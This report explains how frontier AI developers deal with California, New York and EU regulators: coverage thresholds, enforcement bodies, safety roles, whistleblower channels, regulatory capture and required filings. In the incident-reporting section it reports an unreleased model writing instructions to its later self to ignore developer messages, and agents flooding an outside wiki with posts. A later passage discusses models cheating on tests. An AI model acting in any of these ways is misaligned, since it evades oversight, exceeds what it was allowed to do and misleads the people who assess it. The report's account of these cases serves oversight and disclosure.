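# How AI developers deal with regulators and what they must report to governments

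## Frontier developers, the authorities they answer to and the rules in force

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments want information from them because they usually learn about a model's capabilities long before outsiders do, and some of those capabilities may be dangerous. The dangers legislators had in mind include expert help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without human supervision, and models that evade their developer's control.

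As of December 2026, California and the European Union both require leading developers to publish or file safety documents and to report certain accidents. New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The US federal government has no comparable statute and relies mostly on voluntary agreements with companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the thinking behind the Californian law. Policymakers risk locking in rules that do not work if they act too early, and leaving the public exposed if they wait. California therefore let companies design their own safety practices, but required them to disclose the evidence and gave public bodies a way to check it.

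### Which companies the rules cover

All three laws sort developers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, engineers often estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

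California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025), reproduced in full by the legal archive AGORA, defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and 3 × 10^25 on refining the result is a frontier developer. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. For a laboratory like Google DeepMind, this means its parent's revenue counts.

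New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has the same two thresholds. Legislators added them in a March 2026 amendment, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate bill S. 8828, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

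Under both acts, smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large frontier developers. It is hard to name a well-known company in this smaller group because few firms with modest revenue can pay for a frontier-scale training run, though a well-funded start-up could.

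No official list of large frontier developers exists yet, so outsiders have to infer who qualifies. New York's regulator will have to publish a list under the state's section on *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) once companies file their statements. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimated that five to eight firms fall under the Californian law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also wrote that no model had yet reached 10^26 operations, but estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, appear to contradict this. Epoch put Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26 and rated that figure as high-precision. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model could be above or below 10^26.

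Those estimates date from about the middle of 2025, and the leading companies have trained several generations of models since. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX) almost certainly count as large frontier developers today. Meta and Microsoft easily pass the revenue test and probably pass the computing power test too.

The EU's AI Act classifies models instead of companies. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model is classified as having *systemic risk* if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's. Epoch estimates that training OpenAI's original GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the EU threshold but is only about a fifth of California's.

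Epoch found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25. They included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Nvidia, France's Mistral, and China's ByteDance and Huawei. The EU duties apply only to providers that place a model on the EU market, which not all of these developers do. The count is also uncertain, because many developers do not disclose their training compute. Epoch often estimated it from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch checked it against known cases. Epoch listed another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out.

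A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It can also miss models, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. The European rules are more flexible on both counts, because the Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, and designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact warrant it.

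Only the legislature can change California's definitions, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute makes coverage easy for a company to predict, but Epoch's difficulties suggest that it is hard for outsiders to verify.

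### Who receives the information

California split the work between the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and the state attorney general. Cal OES runs the channel for incident reports and receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. It cannot fine anyone. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Under the act's whistleblower protections, employees can also take their concerns to the attorney general, among other officials.

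New York's RAISE Act creates something closer to a conventional supervisor, an office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office can write further rules, and large developers fund it in proportional shares. From January, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its main owners and three people who will answer official inquiries. The office can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or contains false information. For other violations, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

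The EU's counterpart, the European Commission's AI Office, has the strongest formal powers of the group. According to the Commission's FAQ on its enforcement powers, the office can demand information and access to a model to test it, require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to a Commission notice of August 2026.

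It is less clear whether the EU AI Office has enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and keeps its formal powers for cases these do not resolve.

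Two US federal bodies also matter, though neither administers a reporting law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Under both state acts, giving a model to an outside body mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a company can give CAISI an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report. The other is the White House task force that President Trump announced in October 2026 as the "Super Intelligence Force". The *Washington Examiner* reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Reuters reported in December that the task force had set deadlines under the administration's voluntary accord with AI companies.

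### Duties, promises and requests

Some of a company's dealings with these bodies are required by law. For example, a provider that knows it is developing a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, even if the Commission has not asked.

Others rest on a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law required. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is an example. Independent experts drafted it, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral are on the Commission's list of signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act, and the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* provide for them to submit their own account of how they intend to do so.

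An authority can also make a request to an individual company in a specific case. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complicated than the title suggested.

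### When each law takes effect

| Law | Whom it covers | Dates | Who receives reports, and who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations), with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Enacted 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026; annual state reports from 1 January 2027 | Cal OES receives; the attorney general enforces |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027; annual state reports from 1 January 2028 | The DFS office receives; the attorney general enforces, and the DFS office penalizes faulty disclosure statements |
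| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All providers of such models, with extra duties for models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027 | The AI Office does both |

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, shown in the last row, have kept their dates. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those built into regulated products. According to the Commission's announcement, the high-risk rules now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

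Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, compares it with the other two state laws.

### The federal reporting order of 2023 and what followed

The first compulsory AI reporting in the United States was federal and lasted less than fifteen months. It came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Congress had passed no AI law that let the government demand reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows a president to require information from industry for national defense. Companies using more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about their current and planned training runs, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what they had found in red-team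 tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report those too.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this routine. Companies would have had to report every quarter on any qualifying training run under way or planned for the next six months, and to answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The Biden administration had used the 10^26 figure again that month in an export-control rule called the AI Diffusion Framework, which the new administration also abandoned.

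No federal reporting requirement replaced the order. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute, a testing body founded under Biden, but renamed it CAISI in June 2025. A year later Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework that would let the government see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

Compulsory reporting moved to the states. California's legislature adopted the 10^26 threshold in September 2025, after finding that some developers' voluntary disclosures were inconsistent and insufficient. Trump then signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. Days later, according to the law firm Jones Walker, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, but Congress could override the state laws. California's legislators allowed for that by making SB 53 inapplicable wherever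 federal law preempts it. Both states also let their agencies accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict.

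## Who speaks to governments for an AI company

Several departments of a frontier developer share the work of dealing with government. Safety researchers produce the findings officials want, policy staff present them, lawyers decide what the law requires the company to file, and a few executives and directors approve the result. Job titles differ between companies and change often, but most developers divide the work roughly this way.

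### The jobs

At OpenAI, the head of safety and the head of preparedness are closest to the evidence on model safety. OpenAI uses "preparedness" to mean testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and deciding which safeguards it needs. Much of this work is coordination. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Program Manager, Safety* describes a safety review that combines input from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff. Under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

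Anthropic puts more of this authority in one post, the responsible scaling officer, which dates from the first version of its safety framework in 2023. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, checks that safety work has enough resources and receives reports that the company has broken its own policy. Every three to six months, the officer and the chief executive also approve a Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Anthropic does not list dealing with regulators among the officer's duties.

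AI companies speak to governments mainly through their policy vice-presidents and directors, who brief ministers, testify to legislatures, answer public consultations and lobby for or against bills. User-safety teams, which deal with dangerous customers rather than dangerous models, decide when to contact the police. Their decisions can also draw government attention, as when Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa in February 2026.

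Lawyers judge whether an event meets a statutory definition and what the company may redact, and they decide how it answers formal demands. In 2026, for example, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena about advertising, user data and internal policies.

The board oversees all of them. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired when the company restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee a condition of accepting the restructuring. The committee can halt a release even if the model satisfies the company's own risk thresholds.

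### Who holds the posts in late 2026

OpenAI has reorganized its safety leadership more than once this year. In February it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. In July Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice-president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that combining the two would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. It also reports that critics think a safety team inside the research department has less independence and less power to delay a product.

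The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. The company said its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, whom it called its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for these subjects. OpenAI's reply left Scandinaro's position unclear.

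David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should be run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became the company's responsible scaling officer in 2024, according to the news site AI Productivity. He probably still holds the post, although the current policy does not name anyone.

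A New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026 offers a rare chance to compare whom the companies send to speak to legislators. The last column of the table shows their choices, as listed in Chen (2026), *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*.

| Company | Safety leadership | Who decides about severe risks | Chosen for the council hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mia Glaese (research and safety); Saachi Jain (head of safety) | The company's leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Morgan Dwyer, head of policy development and operations |
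| Anthropic | Responsible scaling officer, probably Jared Kaplan | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Logan Graham, head of the Frontier Red Team |
| Google | In 2025, Anca Dragan (AI safety and alignment) and Shane Legg (AGI Safety Council), both at Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Alice Friend, a global director of AI policy |
| Meta | No named post in its 2025 framework | A leadership team | Shane Cahill, director of AI policy and legislation |
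| SpaceXAI | Unnamed "risk owners" for separate areas of risk, in xAI's 2025 framework | Not public | Nobody expected, though the company answered a subpoena |

Of the four companies that took part, only Anthropic sent someone who runs technical tests. The other three sent policy staff, who can explain a company's position but may not be able to say how an experiment was run or what its results leave out.

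### What the rules require of the organization

The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed requirements for these roles. Signatories commit to dividing responsibility for systemic risk among four functions. *Oversight* means supervising the company's whole process for assessing and reducing risk. *Ownership* means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. *Support and monitoring* means helping the owners and checking on them. *Assurance* means giving the board, or another independent body, evidence that the process is adequate. Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

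The Code describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient. A board committee or an independent council has oversight. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks, because their decisions create them. At least one other executive, who is not responsible for research or products, handles support and monitoring. An internal auditor or someone similar provides assurance.

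This affects OpenAI, which has merged safety and research. Under this arrangement, Glaese could own systemic risks but could not also be the separate executive who monitors them. Because OpenAI has signed the Code, it would need to assign the monitoring to someone else, perhaps in compliance, or persuade the AI Office that a different arrangement works. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has one section on who is responsible for managing risk and another on triaging, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents.

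California's SB 53 is less prescriptive and does not require a particular committee or officer. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that a large frontier developer's published safety framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. The company must comply with what it has published, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. If a framework gave a named team the job of approving risk assessments and the company dissolved that team without disclosing the change, the attorney general could sue. A vague description carries less legal risk, so companies have a reason to say little about who does what.

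At the federal level, six companies have promised under the White House's voluntary accord to form internal safety teams.

### From the researcher to the official

A recent case at OpenAI shows how a finding can move through a company. An unreleased model in the Astra family was summarizing its own work so that it could continue a long task after running out of room for the full record. In 27 of these summaries, it inserted instructions to its later self, including some to ignore messages from the developer. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the case and the procedure OpenAI announced with it in September.

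First, someone has to notice an odd result. Reading every summary by hand is impractical, so much depends on automated monitoring. Much also depends on whether the researcher who sees the result treats it as a safety problem or as a bug to fix, because a bug report may never leave the research team.

Under the new procedure, any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, generally complex cases that involve other organizations, take longer and have no fixed deadline. The cases that matter most to an outside victim or a foreign regulator are therefore likely to take the longest, though OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

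The case then goes to the lawyers, who can delay publication for legal reasons, while security staff can ask for a delay until a vulnerability is fixed. These reasons are often sound. For example, publishing the details of an unfixed flaw could help attackers. An employee who argues for disclosing an incident and is overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leadership, but no outside body hears the appeal.

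All of this concerns voluntary publication. Whether the company must report to the state depends on whether the event counts as a critical safety incident. SB 53's definition includes a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The Astra summaries might meet that part of the definition. But the deception must also demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the act reserves "catastrophic" for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that 27 strange summaries in a supervised training run do not meet that standard, in which case the law would not require the company to report them to Cal OES.

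If the lawyers decide that the event qualifies, the company sends Cal OES the date, its reasons for reporting, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the model was being used internally. The official who reads the report has no logs and probably no machine-learning background. Any follow-up questions go back to the company, usually to the lawyers and policy staff who prepared the report.

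Information sometimes fails to get through by this route. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and published their report first. The next day, OpenAI promised a new disclosure procedure. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents the procedure as a way to inform policymakers, researchers and the public, but a policymaker who relies on it learns of a case only when everyone else does.

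Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, had made a similar complaint about the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and they can choose a recipient who does not report to the responsible scaling officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all such reports and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic "may" then tell the public. The policy does not commit it to telling a regulator, although the state laws and the AI Act may require that separately.

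As another internal check, Anthropic shares each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading.

### Whistleblower channels

An employee who thinks the company has held back something important can bypass its procedure. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from disclosing that it has broken the act, or that a catastrophic risk from its work puts the public in specific and substantial danger, and it may not retaliate if they do. They can take the matter to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the company retaliates, they can sue for an injunction ordering it to stop.

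The act's definition of a covered employee leaves gaps. A biosecurity tester at Anthropic clearly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the training cluster and finds the same evidence that a model is dangerous may not. California's general whistleblower law protects that engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. Contractors, who do some of the testing, are not employees. The act also does not protect people who go to the press or post online. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, became well known in September 2026 when he resigned and published warnings on social media.

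Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report such dangers anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. A report can therefore reach the board even if the employee's manager wants to suppress it. Anonymity is harder to guarantee, because only three or four people may have seen a particular test result.

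OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* asks staff to raise safety concerns that discussion has not resolved, but also advises them that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is reasonable advice, though a junior researcher might take it as a reason to keep quiet. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, reviewed an earlier version and worried that the legal department, whose job is to protect the company, had too large a role in handling complaints. OpenAI has since given its compliance team the central role and created a separate category for AI safety concerns. AIWI welcomed both changes but could not tell whether the experts who review these concerns are OpenAI staff or outsiders.

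The EU's AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. People who work for or with a model provider can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act confidentially, in any official EU language. They can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the office through an encrypted inbox. An anonymous tip is often useless if nobody can ask a follow-up question. The EU's general law against retaliation has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, so it is broader than California's law. But most frontier researchers work in the United States, and someone in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on it against an American employer.

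### The conflict of interest

Officials need AI companies' staff to explain what a model can do, and the same companies lobby for particular laws. Often one department does both. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that competitors pose, its Risk Report must add to the technical assessment a description of what the company has done to encourage regulation, including its contacts with policymakers.

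Companies have enough at stake to be tempted to slant the facts. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) gives an earlier example of possible *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulation that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. The example is a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret the rules for high-risk systems narrowly where general-purpose AI was concerned.

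Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande studied this risk in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the United States and asked what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts worried mainly about three outcomes: no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favors some policy goals too heavily over others. They named these channels of influence most often:

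- agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials work on (15 of the 17 interviews)
- advocacy, such as lobbying (13)
- academic capture, in which industry money and access shape research (10)
- information management, or controlling what policymakers get to see (9)
- cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to prestigious people and firms (7)
- media capture (7)

The interviews show what informed people believed in 2024, but they don't measure how far companies changed any law. Seventeen interviews also cannot show how common each channel is, and experts who worry about regulatory capture may have been more willing to take part. Still, information management came up in about half of them, which is striking because the reporting laws of 2025 and 2026 are meant to limit it.

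Research on other industries suggests that the worry is realistic. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined about 30 US federal rules and nearly 1,700 public comments, and found that only business comments influenced the final rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how evidence reaches regulators through public comments, cites both this paper and the study by Wei and colleagues.

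*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the AI industry is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms have most of the resources. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety work can also give companies influence, because companies that design the evaluations and benchmarks can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

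The company frameworks support both sides. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A critic would say that companies drafted the template for their own regulation. But legislators had few other places to find a workable procedure for managing risks that no government had managed before, and the laws turned promises that companies could drop into binding duties. Anthropic, for example, had committed in earlier versions of its policy to pausing if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

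The main argument for close contact between regulators and developers is that without it, regulators would have to learn about new capabilities from product launches or incidents. Wei and colleagues accept that industry participation is an important part of making policy. Companies also disagree with each other, so officials can compare their accounts, and staff do not always repeat their employer's position.

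In *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, Izaguirre (2026) reported that a panel of company representatives told council members that their companies' systems already improve daily life and that the companies focus intensely on safety. People who had recently left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture. Both groups had interests at stake, but the council learned more from hearing both than it would have from the companies alone.

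Events since 2024 also count against the strongest form of the capture argument. California and New York passed binding laws that put the heaviest duties on the largest companies. If those companies had written the rules to keep out smaller competitors, they would probably have wanted the opposite. But federal policy remains largely voluntary, which is one of the outcomes the experts feared.

Whether officials can check what companies tell them seems to matter more than how often they meet. SB 53 helps a little by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover a policy director's claims as well as a formal filing. It does not prohibit a selective briefing in which every sentence is true. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, finding independent funding for AI research, and giving outside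 groups better access to policymakers. A regulator with its own engineers could still talk to company staff every week, but it would know when to ask for test logs to check their claims.

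## Regular filings around a model's release

Frontier developers must provide documents to governments even when nothing has gone wrong. They send some to an authority in confidence, but in California and New York, officials will learn most of what they know about a new model from the company's website, where the public can read it the same day.

| Document | Required by | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
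| Notification of a model with systemic risk | EU AI Act | The Commission, which must also publish a list of such models |
| Safety framework | EU Code of Practice, California, New York | The AI Office gets the full text; the public gets a summary or redacted version |
| Model Report | EU Code of Practice | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Transparency report | California, New York | Everyone |
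| Summary of risks from internal use | California, New York | Cal OES and the DFS office, in confidence |
| Disclosure statement | New York | The DFS office, which publishes a list of the companies that have filed |

### Notifying the European Commission

Of the three laws, only the EU's makes a developer tell the authorities about an individual model while it is still in training. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the test for systemic risk or the provider learns that it will.

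In practice, a provider usually learns early that it will have to notify the Commission. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that training a large model takes a lot of planning and that companies allocate the computing power in advance. The Commission's guidelines therefore expect a provider to estimate the total computing power before the main training run begins, accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgment. A company planning a run of 4 × 10^25 operations would have to notify before training had produced anything to test.

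The notification must contain information showing that the model meets the requirement, which for most models means an estimate of training compute. The Commission learns from it that a large model is coming, but very little about what the model will be able to do.

A provider can argue in the same notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model if it discovers it. After a designation, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

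US officials have had no equivalent since President Trump revoked the 2023 federal order, because neither state act requires a company to announce a model before releasing it.

### The safety framework and the Model Report

The AI Act says little about what a provider should send after the notification. The Code of Practice gives the details for companies that have signed its chapter on safety and security.

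The first filing is the safety framework, which covers the whole company. A signatory must complete it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The signatory then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

In the framework, the company defines tiers of risk, says which risks it would accept, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also estimates when one of its models will reach a higher tier than any so far. It must say what will trigger a quick round of tests during development, such as a certain amount of training compute, and whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on a decision to go ahead. It must also say who inside the company is responsible for each part of the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*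 (2026) provides a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities. It describes their assignment as the part of the Code's rules on responsibility that most needs clarification.

The Model Report covers a single model, and the AI Office must have it by the day the model goes on the market. It includes:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it, how it differs from earlier models and how the company intends it to behave
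- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, with the safety margin it has allowed and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the results of its risk assessment and tests, and the safeguards it has put in place
- reports from independent evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none
- anything the company has learned that changes the wider picture of risk, such as a new training method

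For each relevant test, the company must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Officials can then compare the company's summary with some raw evidence. For example, a low score on a biology test could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to answer, and the samples may show which.

If a model cheats in 2% of its test runs, however, five random transcripts have only about a 10% chance of including a case of cheating. The Code partly makes up for this by also requiring companies to attach any transcripts that materially affect their understanding of the risk, and by letting the AI Office ask for a larger random sample.

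A company may redact the Model Report it sends to the AI Office only where national security law requires it. This could matter for American developers that work with their own government to test their models' knowledge of nuclear weapons, since some of the results may be secret. Companies may not redact trade secrets, because the AI Act already requires the Commission to keep them confidential.

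A company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. By release day it must still send an interim version that gives its reasons for going ahead and describes any changes in the wider risk picture. The public can therefore be using the model for up to three weeks before the regulator sees its test results.

Afterwards, the company must update the report whenever it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety has been seriously weakened. It must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed or when the company will release a more capable one within a month.

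The public sees much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published.

Even the full documents may leave out important choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that safety claims depend on judgments about what "safe" means, which test counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires providers to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

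The criticism is a little too strong for signatories, because they must justify the risks they accept and explain how they decided to proceed. It is fairer about testing, since a company can give the results of every test it ran in its Model Report without explaining why it didn't run more.

### Who signed the Code

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had about two dozen names. Besides the large developers, it included IBM, Cohere, Germany's Aleph Alpha and several small firms that may never train a model with systemic risk. The big Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, were absent.

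xAI explained its decision to sign only the safety and security chapter by saying that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It still owes the AI Office a framework and Model Reports like any other signatory, but has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on documentation and copyright.

In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, defended the company's refusal to sign by saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The second objection has some merit, since the Act doesn't mention a Model Report or five random samples, or set a six-month cycle of updates.

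A company that has not signed the Code but whose model poses systemic risk must still test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. If the company does not follow a European standard either, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code point by point. A company that rejects the Code may therefore still have to work through all of it.

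Under the guidelines, non-signatories can also expect more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favor when it sets a fine. Signing probably means less work for a company with a mature safety program. Refusing makes more sense for a company that objects to a particular measure and has ample legal staff.

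Some duties apply whether or not a company signs, and whether or not its model poses systemic risk. Each provider must use the AI Office's template to publish a summary of its training content. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before it puts a model on the market. The representative checks the company's compliance, keeps copies of its documentation and deals with the authorities.

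### What California and New York require companies to publish

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large frontier developer's published safety framework to cover ten subjects. They include how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

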